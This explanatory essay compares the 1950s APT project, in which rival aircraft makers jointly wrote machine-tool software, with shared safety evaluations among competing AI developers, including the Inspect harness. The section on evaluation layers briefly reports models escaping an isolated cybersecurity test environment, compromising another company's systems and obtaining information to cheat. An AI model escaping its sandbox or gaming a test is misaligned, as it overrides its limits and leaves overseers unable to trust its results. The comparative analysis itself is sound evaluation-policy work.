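# The APT joint programming project of the 1950s as a precedent for safety tests built jointly by competing AI developers

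## What was APT, and what is being compared with it?

APT, short for Automatically Programmed Tools, is a computer language and software system for controlling machine tools, the powered machines that cut metal parts to shape. Competing American aircraft makers wrote its first working version together in the late 1950s. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised the underlying idea and coordinated the early work, and the industry's trade association, the Aircraft Industries Association (AIA), sponsored the joint effort. The US Air Force paid for the laboratory's share. *Origins of the APT Language for Automatically Programmed Tools*, a 1978 history by Douglas Ross, calls the project the world's first major cooperative programming venture. Ross had led the technical work, so he was not a neutral judge, but the project did produce a system that its members used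 and that later became a formal standard.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also compete with one another, and they have begun to build or propose shared tests of whether their models are dangerous. APT is a well-documented case of rivals working together on software they all needed. Comparing APT with these tests can help show which arrangements let competitors cooperate, and which difficulties of AI testing the aircraft makers never faced.

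### Numerical control and its arithmetic

Numerical control means steering a machine tool by coded numbers, originally on punched tape, instead of by hand or template. The typical machine is a mill, which carves a part out of a block of metal with a moving, spinning cutter. A skilled machinist can guide the cutter by hand, but only for fairly simple shapes. For harder shapes, workshops used tracing, in which a stylus followed a template and motors moved the cutter to match. In *The Automatically Programmed Tool System*, the project's 1959 manual, Ross described templates for complex parts as costly and slow to make, and poorly suited to design changes.

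John T. Parsons, of the Parsons Corporation in Michigan, proposed to the Air Force a milling machine controlled by punched tape. He wanted it to make templates for helicopter rotor blades. The Air Force gave him a contract in July 1949, and he subcontracted the control work to MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory. In February 1951 the Air Force moved the contract to the laboratory, which demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

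On such a machine, an electronic unit called the director reads the tape. Each instruction usually consists of one number for each direction the machine can move in, plus one for time. The director then drives the cutter to a new point, normally in a straight line, so the machine can only approximate a curve with a series of short straight cuts. How short the cuts must be depends on the tolerance, the largest error the designer will accept.

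A straight cut between two points on a circle of radius *R* strays furthest from the curve at its middle, by *R*(1 − cos(*θ*/2)), where *θ* is the angle between the two points as seen from the centre. If that distance equals the tolerance *t*, and *θ* is small, the whole circle takes about π√(*R*/2*t*) cuts. On the television programme *Automatically Programmed Tools* (MIT Science Reporter, 1959), Ross demonstrated a small part with a top edge of four-inch radius and a tolerance of a hundredth of an inch. At those values a full circle needs about 45 cuts, and a tolerance of a thousandth of an inch raises the number to about 140. A curved surface needs many such passes side by side, so a complex part could require many thousands of separate cuts, by Ross's estimate in the manual.

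Every cut also had to be corrected for the size of the cutter. The tape controls the position of the cutter's centre, but the outer edge cuts the metal, so the programmed path has to run at the right distance from the surface of the finished part. Before APT, people did most of this work with desk calculators. On a machine that moves in three directions, a part with five thousand cuts needed twenty thousand numbers, and an error in any of them could spoil the part.

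### What APT did, and who built it

APT used a computer to do the arithmetic. A part programmer, who was trained in metal cutting but not necessarily in mathematics, described the part and the cutter's route in abbreviated English. CIRCLE, with a centre and a radius, defined a circle, TAN TO meant "tangent to", and GO LFT sent the cutter left along the next curve. The computer translated these instructions, called the part program, and calculated the cutter's positions. Software called a postprocessor then converted the result into the code for a particular machine tool. The Air Force's Air Materiel Command funded the Servomechanisms Laboratory's work on the system, while the aircraft makers assigned their own programmers to it through the AIA.

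The sponsors advertised large savings. In its *1959 Annual Report* (1959), the AIA, by then renamed the Aerospace Industries Association, compared the control tape to the paper roll of a player piano and put the saving in skilled labour at 80 to 95 per cent. Its example was a wing rib that took 200 hours to program by hand and five with APT. That saving, 97.5 per cent, is above the association's own range, so the rib was evidently an especially favourable example. Ross was more careful in the manual, where he declined to write on the economics of APT and called for proper studies.

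Ross's 1959 manual lists contributors from fourteen plants belonging to ten firms. Boeing had three plants (Renton, Seattle and Wichita), Convair two (San Diego and Fort Worth) and Martin two (Baltimore and Denver). Chance Vought, Douglas, IBM, Lockheed, North American, Northrop and United Aircraft had one each. Nine of the firms made aircraft. The tenth, IBM, made computers, including the model 704, for which the members wrote the first system. MIT's laboratory is a fifteenth entry and the only university on the list. Accounts of the project often refer to a "14-company team", a phrase from Ross's 1978 history, but the 1959 list doesn't support that count.

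Other figures from the period are hard to reconcile with this one, partly because people used "company" and "plant" loosely. Ross wrote in the manual that the first planning meeting drew 21 people from fourteen "aircraft companies and plants", and that MIT later sent a trial version to seventeen companies. J. Francis Reintjes, the laboratory's director, told the MIT Science Reporter audience that 19 aircraft plants had helped, whereas the Aerospace Industries Association wrote of 19 member companies. Membership was also growing. Ross noted that more companies had joined since February 1959, in a paper excerpted in *APT*, an entry in hopl.info's online catalogue of programming languages. Ten firms is the safest count for the first complete version because it is based on a count of named firms.

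The correction matters for a comparison with AI because the difficulty there is getting separate owners to cooperate, and three Boeing plants had no commercial secrets to protect from one another. Ten firms is still more than the four (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) that founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, in 2023.

### Safety evaluations and their three layers

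A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* has a similar definition, covering both a model's capabilities and behaviour.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into computer systems. Testers set up an isolated computer that runs a program with a known security flaw, and they place a secret string of characters where only someone who exploits the flaw can read it. They give the model a written task, a way to type commands and a time limit. The model solves the task if it returns the string, and its score is the share of such tasks it solves out of, say, a hundred.

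Testers can use the same tasks for two purposes. Before the developer adds safeguards, the tasks help to establish the most the model can do, in what the Frontier Model Forum calls a maximal capability evaluation. Afterwards, they help to show whether the safeguards work, for instance whether the model now refuses the tasks or can still be made to do them by a cleverly worded request. Other evaluations are less mechanical. In red-teaming, people (often experts) probe a model for weaknesses much as an attacker would. In an uplift study, researchers compare volunteers who have access to a model with volunteers who have, for example, only web search. Automated tests with fixed scoring are the easiest to share, since another developer can rerun them and compare the scores.

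Whatever developers share for this purpose falls into three layers:

- **Software that runs the tests.** An evaluation harness starts the isolated computer, passes the task to the model, records what the model does and calculates the score. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published an open-source framework for evaluations.
- **Test items.** These are the tasks themselves, with their flawed programs, hidden strings and marking rules. They lose their value if they find their way into a model's training data, because the model may then score well without the ability that the test is meant to measure.
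- **Institutions.** Somebody has to decide which tests a developer must run, what score is a cause for concern and who may see the results. Government testers do some of this work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a self-regulatory body for it in 2026, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

Developers can share one layer without sharing the others. Two companies might use the same harness and keep their test items secret, or use the same items and disagree about what score should delay a release. A failure in one layer can still damage the next, as when a flaw in the software spoils the test items. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, citing the company's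 preliminary account, reports that the models compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat.

APT corresponds most closely to the software layer. Its members shared a general program into which each plant could feed its own work, much as a developer can feed its own test items into a common harness. APT had little that corresponds to the test items themselves. The trial version came with a few sample parts, but these were for checking APT itself. The AIA did supply an institution, but its role was to organise the writing and distribution of software. The project's stated objective was a "universal automatic programming system", and it did not include judging members' aircraft parts.

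### What would make the precedent informative

There is no known evidence that anyone who built or proposed a shared safety evaluation took the APT Project as a model, so similarities between them are not a sign of influence. APT is useful for comparison because it is a finished case with a known outcome and unusually full records. How much it can teach depends on whether its participants had incentives similar to those of AI developers, whether they were building a similar kind of object, and whether that object had to change at a similar pace.

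The incentives are only partly similar. An aircraft maker that helped to write APT expected to use it on parts that it had to produce anyway, and a better system made its own workshop faster. AI developers likewise use evaluation software, and a good harness saves each of them labour. But a safety evaluation can reveal problems with the developer's own product. The Frontier Model Forum describes capability tests as a way to identify the safeguards that a model needs, and safeguard tests as a way to guide deployment decisions. A more demanding test may therefore mean more work or a later release for the company that helped to write it, whereas an aircraft maker ran no comparable risk by improving APT.

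The objects differ more sharply, because an APT user could check the result against the physical world. In the discussion excerpted by hopl.info, Ross admitted that nobody could be quite sure that a part program expressed what its author had in mind. His group therefore inspected the cutter's path in pictures or tables and cut some trial parts in styrofoam, where a mistake would not break a tool. An inspector could then measure the finished metal part. Testers of an AI model have no comparable physical check. If the model solves none of the hundred break-in tasks, they still have to find out whether it lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

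APT had to keep pace with growing demands from the start. Ross observed in the manual that every success of numerical control brought pressure to apply it to more complicated parts, and he wanted a system that could expand without a complete rewrite. This seems to have worked. In 1978 he judged the structure of both the language and the system essentially unchanged after some twenty years. AI developers release new models only months apart. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to repeat safeguard evaluations when they fine-tune a model further, change its data or safeguards, or give it a new tool. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) says that planned increases in model size can also affect when a developer needs to test. A well-built test harness might outlast many generations of models, as APT outlasted many aircraft designs, but a fixed set of test items is unlikely to,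 because it stops distinguishing between models once they can all solve every item.

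## How did rival aircraft companies build one system?

### From a milling machine to a programming problem

The milling machine that MIT demonstrated in 1952 could follow coded numbers, but somebody had to produce them. MIT staff worked on that problem in small steps. John Runyon wrote a library of routines for Whirlwind, MIT's own computer, which did many of the calculations and prepared the control tape. In 1955 Arnold Siegel demonstrated a small system that accepted a symbolic description of a part, although it handled only flat shapes made of straight lines and circles.

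Based on this work, the Servomechanisms Laboratory proposed to the Air Force that the laboratory set aside further engineering and concentrate on programming. The Air Force agreed, and in June 1956 it redirected the laboratory's contract towards automatic programming for three- and five-axis milling machines. Almost all the engineers on the earlier project had left in 1955 to manufacture control equipment commercially, so the job went to Douglas Ross's group of programmers, who started in September, three months late. In his 1978 history, Ross admitted that nobody in the group had experience with numerical control and that only he had experience with programming.

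Ross thought the contract called for something industry could use, not another feasibility study. But he saw that his group was too small to write a system for every kind of part. His first plan was to build a general core and let each user add the routines it needed. He wrote in the 1959 manual that this plan was flawed because a complete system was so complex and expensive that only a few companies might have been willing and able to finish one. The rest of the industry would have waited a long time for the benefits.

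### The companies refuse, then agree

In January 1957 Ross presented the work in Dallas to the AIA's Subcommittee for Numerical Control. The Air Force's monitor for the MIT contract had suggested the contact. The Air Force had bought numerically controlled machine tools for many of the subcommittee members' plants and planned to begin installing them that summer, so each company was under some pressure to work out how to use them.

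On 1 March, at a meeting of the companies' programmers in Los Angeles, Ross invited them to send experienced people to MIT to write a shared system. They declined because, according to the AIA minutes quoted in Ross's history, most plants were already using their computing staff to the full. Ross also wrote in his notes at the time that Boeing had nearly finished its own library of routines and that the group seemed afraid of MIT's more general approach. The only immediate result was a set of working groups, including a planning group of MIT and four aircraft companies.

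The companies changed their minds within eight weeks. During that time MIT gave the industry a ten-day course on numerical control, which included lectures on APT. On 23 and 24 April the programmers met again in Los Angeles and compared the methods of North American, Lockheed and Boeing with MIT's. They concluded that MIT's approach was the most efficient in the long run because it could expand. They also found that the plants, including Boeing's, could adapt much of the code they had already written.

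The programmers estimated the job at 56 man-months, not counting MIT's coordination, and set October 1957 as the target. That is four months' work for fourteen people, which made joining look like a small commitment. They wanted MIT to coordinate the project by explaining the concept, following each plant's progress, helping with technical problems and assembling the results. Because MIT made no aircraft, no company had to take direction from a rival.

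The subcommittee approved the joint effort on 26 April. In 1978, Ross recalled that an equipment supplier had treated the members to a very generous open bar the evening before, and he wondered whether a quieter evening would have changed the vote. A more serious consideration appears in a letter that was waiting for him at MIT, in which Convair's Fort Worth plant expressed an "acute interest" in APT but did not want to be the only participant. The vote addressed that concern by showing Convair that others were committed too.

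### One week together, then back to the plants

The project began at MIT in the week of 20 May 1957. Most of the 21 representatives were experienced programmers. In five days they designed a first system, mainly for two-dimensional parts, and divided the programming into tasks.

Ross had announced that the project would follow a "semi-democratic" procedure. The group could debate freely as long as he thought it was making adequate progress. If he thought it was not, he would make the decision himself. He used this authority during the first week, although he was ill for much of it. Siegel, Donald Clements of MIT and Dale Smith of North American stood in for him.

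The group agreed with little argument to write the system for the IBM 704, because almost all the interested companies had one or planned to have one soon. This was lucky for the project, since the companies had chosen compatible computers before anyone asked them to cooperate.

Somebody suggested that bringing all the programmers together at MIT would be quickest, but Ross wrote that this was "not feasible at that time". The companies' answer in March suggests the reason was that they had few programmers to spare. The representatives therefore agreed on programming conventions and returned to their own plants to write their pieces. Convair's San Diego plant took the program that translated the part programmer's statements, Boeing's Seattle plant took the one that diagnosed errors, and MIT took the central control program. The plants were to report to MIT twice a month, and MIT was to send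 the whole group a monthly report. The group handled all other communication by mail and telephone.

Ross wrote the original version of the language alone; the group did not divide its design in the same way. In April the group had asked Vic Benetar of Lockheed to propose a standard vocabulary, but Ross thought that Benetar's suggestions did not fit the three-dimensional work MIT had in mind. He wrote his own version over the weekend after the meeting and circulated it as a proposal on 14 June. All the users would depend on this language, and the companies added to it later.

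### Ten months of work by mail

Convair's San Diego plant, which was responsible for translation, dropped out by 10 June, about three weeks after the project began. This was a serious loss because every part program had to go through translation first. It took a month to persuade the plant to rejoin. On 14 August, Charlie Swift of Convair spent a day with Ross at MIT, and they worked out the basic translation scheme, nearly twelve weeks after the first meeting had assigned the task.

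Progress elsewhere was "very erratic", to adapt a phrase Ross used later, in 1978. At the end of August, Ross began writing the coordinator's reports with Clements, and he used them to criticise any part of the project he thought needed it.

In a report dated 22 October, Ross proposed a change that made Convair's task much simpler. Two days later Swift, who had evidently not yet seen the proposal, wrote to a colleague at Boeing that it was useless for Convair's programmers to continue until the language was more settled. Ross did not receive a copy of this complaint until 31 October. Slow mail was partly to blame, but the bigger problem was that Ross was still changing the design five months into the work. AI developers who share code online would learn of such a change within minutes, but they would be just as stuck if nobody had decided what their part of the software should do.

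The system was not finished by the end of October. In late November Ross was still asking Convair for changes to the punched cards that it was due to send on 1 December. By early 1958 most of the participating companies had delivered their cards, and MIT combined the separate programs into one.

### The field trial and the first complete version

MIT shipped the trial version to seventeen companies in April 1958, six months after the target date. The package contained about 8,000 punched cards, instructions for computer operators and part programmers, and about 200 pages of preliminary documentation, which the programmers had prepared for their individual programs. MIT had already lowered its expectations to get this far, and it intended the version for testing, not production.

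Ross described most of the faults the companies found as clerical, but some reflected "significant system inadequacies". While correcting them, the programmers also added several features they had planned for the second phase. The resulting system was better than they had intended and could do almost all basic three-dimensional work automatically, so they dropped "2D" from its name and called it APT II Phase I.

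Phase I left out contributions from many of the companies, which the project kept for early use in Phase II. The ten firms in the manual's list had all worked on the project, but not all of them necessarily had code in the first complete version. Volunteers had joined on an estimate of four months' work, yet a company could pay a programmer for a year and still have to wait for a later release to see the work in use.

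### MIT hands over

MIT had never intended to run the project for long, because its main business was research. In June 1958 it handed coordination to a new APT Project Coordinating Group under the AIA, in which it was to continue as an ordinary member. Dale Smith of North American became chairman. The other companies accepted a competitor's employee as head of the shared work before the AIA approved written rules for the project, the APT Project Directive, in March 1959.

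In practice, the laboratory remained more than an ordinary member. It worked with Smith's group to turn the trial version into Phase I, and it wrote most of the documentation from notes that the companies supplied. Ross recalled that the transition "was not easy" and that the project continued to have difficulties. On 25 July, a month after he had given up the coordinator's job, he issued a "Post Coordinator's Report". It brought together many of the unsolved problems and proposed solutions, which completed the specification of Phase I. Both accounts of the handover quoted here are Ross's, and Smith might have told this part of the story differently. Even so, the division of labour recorded in the manual shows that the industry group could not yet have finished the system without MIT.

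### The public showing

The AIA, the Air Materiel Command and MIT presented APT to the press at MIT on 25 February 1959. More than sixty journalists attended, and each press kit included an aluminium ashtray milled with APT. A newspaper report, which *The New Yorker* reprinted as a joke, described a machine that could take instructions in English and teach other machines to carry them out. The report quoted an Air Force general who expected the country to "build a war machine that nobody would want to tackle", and ended by mentioning the ashtray.

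Such coverage greatly overstated what Phase I could do. In the manual, Ross complained that people tended to present APT's potential capabilities as existing ones. In 1978, he more bluntly described the results on show as "almost-working". The 1959 publicity is therefore weaker evidence of APT's success than it appears.

Some technical journals were more sober, noting that aircraft companies and other users had written their own programs comparable in many respects to Phase I, and that the joint project's importance lay in its later versions. Ross agreed. After 21 months, about four times as long as planned, the project had roughly caught up with what some companies could already do alone, so a company that judged it only by its first release would have had little reason to stay. The joint system's advantages were that all the members could use it and that they had designed it to grow.

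### Northrop keeps a second option

At least one member, Northrop, also pursued an alternative instead of waiting for APT, according to a memoir by Max Brown, who joined the company's Lines and Data department in 1957. Northrop had been close to the project from the beginning, and Bernard Gaiennie of Northrop chaired the subcommittee that approved it.

In late 1957 or early 1958, Northrop acquired three milling machines with controllers made by the Bendix Corporation. Northrop was preparing to build the jet that became the T-38 trainer, and possibly a second model. Its manufacturing division wanted a system it could use at once, so it chose a small Bendix computer, the G-15D, which came with programs for punching the controllers' tapes. Northrop began making tapes with it in 1958 and continued for at least three years.

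The Bendix system gave Northrop a usable tool early, but at first it took a great deal of labour. Staff wrote programs to calculate the cutter's positions, copied the printed results onto forms by hand, and then typed the numbers twice so that a special typewriter could detect any differences. The computer could take eight hours or more to punch the control tape for a large part. Bendix later supplied a routine that let Northrop's programs punch the tape directly, but it stopped if two points lay too close together. Brown could not remember Bendix ever correcting the fault. Northrop's programmers had no listing of the routine's code and depended on Bendix to repair it, so they added a check to their own program to avoid the fault.

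Brown wrote that Northrop knew APT's schedule was uncertain, but he left open whether the company bought the Bendix computer for this reason "or because of other considerations". One obvious consideration is that Bendix had also made the controllers on the new machines.

Ross's accounts confirm part of Brown's story. The manual lists Northrop's Hawthorne plant among the contributors to APT, and the 1978 history shows that the project had missed its October 1957 target, so the APT trial version was still some months away when Northrop received its machines. Brown is the only source for the Bendix purchase and the possible motives behind it.

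Northrop could take part in APT without relying on it, and its decision did the other members no obvious harm, because each of them needed the system for its own parts. But if an AI developer helped write a shared safety test and still based its release decisions on its own tests, outsiders would find it harder to compare its model with those of its competitors. Allowing that comparison is one of the main reasons to have a shared test.

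### Did remote work fail?

The companies changed their method for the next major version, APT III. Programmers came together in a central project in San Diego. The project produced APT III in 1961, and the AIA published the documentation in six volumes.

The members had probably come to see dispersed work as second best. The idea of bringing everyone to one site dated from the start of the project, and the months of work by mail had been slow and uneven. A central site also made it much harder for employers to give programmers other assignments, a problem that better communication could not solve. Ross observed in the manual that a programmer's effectiveness on APT fell rapidly when the employer added such assignments.

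But distance was only one cause of delay. MIT's group worked in one place and had serious troubles too. By mid-April 1957 it had lost two of its three original research assistants, one of them to six months of Air Force duty, and the third had announced that he would leave. Ross was also spending weeks at a time on a separate military project for the B-58 bomber. Nobody had an established method for designing such a language or managing so large a programming team. The central calculation, which moved the cutter along a surface, was difficult wherever people worked on it. MIT's programmers began developing it in November 1956 and, by Ross's account, did not have a really satisfactory version until 1961.

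The companies' position had also changed by the time of the San Diego project. In March 1957 they had refused Ross's request to lend scarce programmers to an untried idea. By 1959 they had a system that they had tested in their own plants, which probably made it easier to justify sending people away to improve it. Remote work was late and frustrating, but it gave them that system when they would not have agreed to work more closely. The San Diego project is therefore only weak evidence that remote work had failed. It better supports the conclusion that rivals may accept closer cooperation once a looser arrangement has given them something worth improving.

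## What design let separate firms write parts of one system, and can AI test software copy it?

The programmers who left MIT in May 1957 could write their pieces of APT in separate plants because each program took in data in one agreed form and left its results in another. Convair, for example, could work on translation without knowing how MIT's program moved the cutter. Ross wrote in 1978 that the group had no guidelines for such a system, but that spreading the work over so many places forced them to make every aspect of it modular. A plant could still be held up when the agreed forms changed, as Convair was in autumn 1957.

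### From English words to punched tape

In the manual, Ross described APT as an imaginary special-purpose computer. A deck of punched cards made an ordinary IBM 704 behave like this "APT computer," which read part programs and produced instructions for machine tools in three phases.

The first phase was translation. One program looked up each word of the part program in a set of dictionaries, and a second turned the results into coded instructions. When a statement defined a shape, a third program converted the definition into a standard form. A part programmer could define a circle by its centre and radius, by three points on it, or by a radius and two lines it touched. The third program always stored a centre and a radius, so later programs had to handle only one form of definition for a circle. Ross wrote that the group divided translation into three programs to make the work easier to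 share among the companies, and that the division also made the system easier to modify.

The second phase calculated the cutter's path as a list of positions for the cutter's centre, spaced so that straight moves between them would stay within the tolerance.

In the third phase, a postprocessor adapted this list to one type of director, the electronic unit that drives the machine tool. A heavy machine that takes a corner too fast will overshoot and may damage the part. The postprocessor checked for this and, if needed, slowed the machine below the speed the part programmer had specified. A final program translated the result into the director's code. A company with an unusual machine could therefore write a postprocessor for it and leave most of APT unchanged.

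The companies also needed a few rules for joining their programs. Each company began the names of its shared data with its own letter, so two companies could not use the same name for different things. Each programmer listed the inputs his program required.

In March 1957 Ed Carlberg of Boeing sent Ross a paper, quoted in the 1978 history, that argued for as little standardisation as compatibility allowed. Carlberg thought that shared definitions mattered far more than shared words. Two plants could still exchange part programs after minor changes if one wrote "curve" where the other wrote "circle", but if they defined the shape differently, somebody would have to start again from the drawing.

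### Why a library of routines would clog

The obvious way to build such a system was to collect subroutines, small programs that each do one job, and add a supervising program to select them, but Ross thought a library of this kind was "doomed to clogging and congestion". Several aircraft companies already had such libraries, and he conceded that they worked well at first. He expected trouble as they grew, because each new routine would have to fit with all the others. Eventually a change that looked simple to a user might be impossible without rebuilding the whole system.

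Ross compared it to a stone wall, whose builder has to fit together blocks of many shapes. His alternative, the "systematized solution," was a central procedure that did most of the computing for a whole class of problems. Programmers wrote it once and then attached simple routines of only one or two types. Ross admitted that people familiar with the idea could not agree on how to define it, but APT's path calculation is a clear example.

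APT treated every curve as the line where two surfaces meet. A circle on a flat part, for instance, is where an upright cylinder meets a plane. For each kind of surface, the central procedure needed two routines:

- **Normal vector.** Given a point on the surface, this routine finds the direction that points straight out from it.
- **Directed distance.** Given any point and a direction, this routine finds how far away the surface is in that direction.

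Both routines are easy to write for a plane. If the plane consists of the points **x** for which **n**·**x** = *k*, and **n** has length one, then the normal vector is **n** everywhere. The distance to the plane from a point **p** in the direction **d** is (*k* − **n**·**p**)/(**n**·**d**). For a cylinder, the distance comes from a quadratic equation, but the routine's inputs and output have the same format.

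To follow the curve where two surfaces met, the central procedure moved a trial point a short way along the tangent. The length of this step depended on the tolerance and on how sharply the surfaces curved. The step took the point slightly off the curve, so the procedure moved it back and forth between the surfaces until it settled where they met. It then moved the cutter forward and adjusted it in the same way until it sat correctly against both surfaces. The procedure stored the cutter's position and repeated these steps until the cutter reached a third surface, which marked the end of the cut.

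No step in this procedure depends on the kind of surface, so programmers could add new kinds without changing it. Suppose the system handles ten kinds. Writing a separate routine for every pair that could meet, including two surfaces of the same kind, would take 55 routines, and an eleventh kind would take eleven more. Ross's method needs two routines per kind, or 20 for ten kinds. Programmers at a plant that worked with an unusual wing surface could write the two routines for it without understanding the rest of the calculation.

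Some of APT still resembled the libraries that Ross criticised. The program that converted definitions of shapes was a collection of subroutines with a dispatcher, and he acknowledged that parts of the system had "not yet succumbed" to the new method. The central calculation also settled very slowly, or never, for certain combinations of shapes. The design made APT easier to expand mainly where Ross's group had found a general method.

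### A part program, line by line

Ross's manual includes a sample program for a rocker arm cam, a flat part with three rounded corners, two straight sides and a curved top. The first half, shown below, cuts the outside edge. Positions are in inches, and the calculated coordinates are derived from Ross's definitions.

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `TL RAD/ +1.0, INCH` | Sets the cutter's radius |
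| `TOLER/ +.005, INCH` | Sets the tolerance at five thousandths of an inch |
| `FEDRAT/80, IPM` | Sets the speed at 80 inches per minute |
| `HEAD 1, MODE 1, ON SPIN` | Selects machine settings and starts the spindle |
| `LOOK TN, TN CK PT/ 2.5, -5, 0` | Guides the calculation in a way that Ross expected later versions to make unnecessary |
| `CIR 1`, `CIR 2` | Define circles of radius 6 around (0, 0) and (5, 0) |
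| `PNT A` | Defines the lower point where those circles cross, (2.5, −5.454) |
| `LINE 1`, `CIR 3` | Define a vertical line through `PNT A` and a circle of radius 2 around it |
| `PNT B` | Defines the lower point where that line and circle cross, (2.5, −7.454) |
| `CIR 4`, `CIR 5`, `CIR 6` | Define the three corners, as circles of radius 1 around (0, 0), (5, 0) and `PNT B` |
| `FROM, POINT/ 2.5, 5, 5` | Gives the cutter's starting position, which the program names `SET PT` |
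| `ON KUL, GO TO/ 2.5, 5, 0` | Turns on the coolant and lowers the cutter beside the part |
| `IN DIR, VECTOR/ -1, 0, 0` | Points the next move to the left |
| `GO PAST, LINE/ RIGHT, TAN TO, CIR 4, RIGHT, TAN TO, CIR 6` | Defines the part's left side, `LINE 2`, and moves the cutter just beyond it |
| `WITH, TL RGT, GO LFT, ALONG/ LINE 2` | Keeps the cutter to the right of the line, turns left and cuts down the side |
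| `GO FWD, ALONG/ CIR 6` | Rounds the bottom corner |
| `GO FWD, ALONG, LINE/` … | Cuts up the right side, along a line that touches `CIR 6` and `CIR 5` |
| `GO FWD, ALONG/ CIR 5` | Rounds the upper right corner |
| `GO FWD, ALONG, CIRCLE/` … | Cuts across the top, along a circle of radius 7 around `PNT A` |
| `GO FWD, ALONG/ CIR 4, UNTIL, TOOL, TAN, LINE 2` | Rounds the last corner and stops where the side began |
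| `OF KUL`, `GO DLTA/ 0, 0, 5` | Turns off the coolant and raises the cutter five inches |
| `OF SPIN, GO TO/ SET PT`, `STOP` | Stops the spindle and returns the cutter to the start |

The part programmer did not have to work out where `PNT A` was. It lies six inches from the centres of both upper corners, so a circle of radius seven around it meets the one-inch corners smoothly. If a designer made the part an inch wider, the programmer could change 5 to 6 in the definitions of `CIR 2` and `CIR 5`, and the sides, the top and the bottom corner would adjust. In the paper excerpted by hopl.info, Ross considered this ability to absorb design changes one of the language's most important features.

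The first cut shows how such statements became numbers. The cutter's radius is one inch, so its centre has to travel one inch outside the part's left side, from (−3.786, 5) to (0.604, −8.090). The director needs the distance to move in each of the three directions (+4.390, −13.090 and 0 inches) and the time the move takes at the programmed speed, 10.4 seconds. The holes on the tape would depend on the director's code. The cutter changes direction by about 108 degrees before this cut, so the postprocessor might slow it down and lengthen the time.

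The straight side needs only that one instruction, but the bottom corner takes about 18 short cuts at Ross's tolerance, and the whole outside edge takes about 55. At four numbers per cut, APT would turn fewer than thirty statements into about 220 numbers.

### A small AI test in Inspect

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, an open-source evaluation harness, and a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Inspect's documentation includes a small example, `security_guide`, which tests how well a model advises people on computer security. Although it is only a teaching example, it has the same main parts as a test for a dangerous ability.

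UK AISI's *Inspect*, the introduction to the harness, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is usually a table with one column for the questions and another for the correct answers or marking guidance. One question in `security_guide` is about how to store passwords for a login system. The answer column calls for a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. (Hashing scrambles a password so that a thief cannot easily recover it, and salt is random data that makes each scrambled password different.)

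The solver controls how the model produces its answer. According to UK AISI's *Tutorial*, the solver in `security_guide` first prompts the model to act as a computer security expert and reply in a few words, then sends it the question. More elaborate solvers can make the model criticise its own draft or let it use tools over many turns.

The scorer grades the answer. A program cannot easily recognise every correct description of password storage, so `security_guide` uses a language model as the grader. The model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another grader. The tutorial's command avoids this by using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade the answers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

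The model connection links the solver to the tested model and is the code that communicates with one company's service. UK AISI's *Model APIs* describes how this code converts Inspect's messages, tools and settings into the form that service requires. A user with the right software package and access key can therefore run the same test on an Anthropic or Google model by changing the model's name in the command.

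For the password question, Inspect sends the instruction and the question through the connection, receives a short reply, gives that reply to the grader with the expected answer, and records the verdict. It repeats this for each question and writes a log containing the inputs, expected answers, scores, timings, settings and model name. Researchers can read the log in a viewer or load it into a table for analysis.

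UK AISI's tutorial also includes a capture-the-flag test, which is closer to the safety evaluations that developers care about. The test's solver lets the model use tools over many turns, and its scorer only has to check whether the answer contains a hidden string.

### Who uses Inspect

Several organisations outside Britain's government use the Inspect harness. The AI Security Institute says that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect and now builds all its new evaluations on it. The institute also helped CAISI (the US government's testing body) and METR (a research organisation that evaluates models) adopt Inspect's tools for isolated test environments.

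The evidence that frontier developers use Inspect is weaker. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, a set of notes on a talk, records the speaker saying that Anthropic, DeepMind and "Grok" (the name of xAI's model) had adopted it. This is a second-hand account from someone promoting the software. Even if it is accurate, a research team can use Inspect without its company relying on the results to decide whether to release a model.

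### Where the hard work sits

APT and Inspect have roughly corresponding parts, although some pairs are closer than others:

| APT | Inspect | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Part program | Task (dataset, solver and scorer) | A part program describes the desired object, while a task also contains the rule for marking the result |
| Postprocessor | Model connection | A postprocessor only sends instructions out, while a model connection also brings back the reply |
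| List of cutter positions | Log | The list is a plan for the cutting, while the log is a record of a finished test |

The comparison between APT's list of cutter positions and the test log is the weakest. Both are files in a common format that other programs can use, but the log contains what the model did, whereas an APT user could not learn from the list whether the machine had cut the part correctly.

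APT's division of labour carries over well to Inspect. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists the kinds of component that outsiders can write in their own software packages, including model connections, solvers, scorers, tools and isolated environments. It lists environments from both the institute and another organisation, Meridian. Inspect finds an installed package automatically, so an AI developer can add a component without waiting for anyone to assemble a new version, whereas APT's members had to wait for MIT to do so.

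Ross's systematized solution carries over less well. In APT, the central procedure contained most of the difficult mathematics, and the attached routines were comparatively simple. Inspect's core does useful general work, but the hard parts of a safety evaluation are left to whoever writes its dataset, solver and scorer. That developer has to decide what task to set, how to get a model to show its full ability and what to accept as success, so a component can be compatible with Inspect and still measure the wrong thing.

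Carlberg's point about definitions applies here too. Two developers could both use Inspect and report the share of tasks their models solved. If one allowed a single attempt at each task and the other allowed three, they would mean different things by "solved."

### A part has a drawing, but a score does not

APT's output also depended on choices inside the software. Ross wrote that many of its programs contained numerical settings that nobody could optimise by analysis alone. A small change to one could sometimes double the speed of calculation without noticeably affecting precision. But whatever the settings, a user could measure the finished rocker arm and check whether its edge was within five thousandths of an inch of the drawing.

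The companies had a common test piece for such comparisons, an aluminium part with curves and pockets that the AIA subcommittee had established before the joint project began. Carlberg used it to demonstrate Boeing's programming language. Two plants with completely different software could both make the piece and measure the results in the same way.

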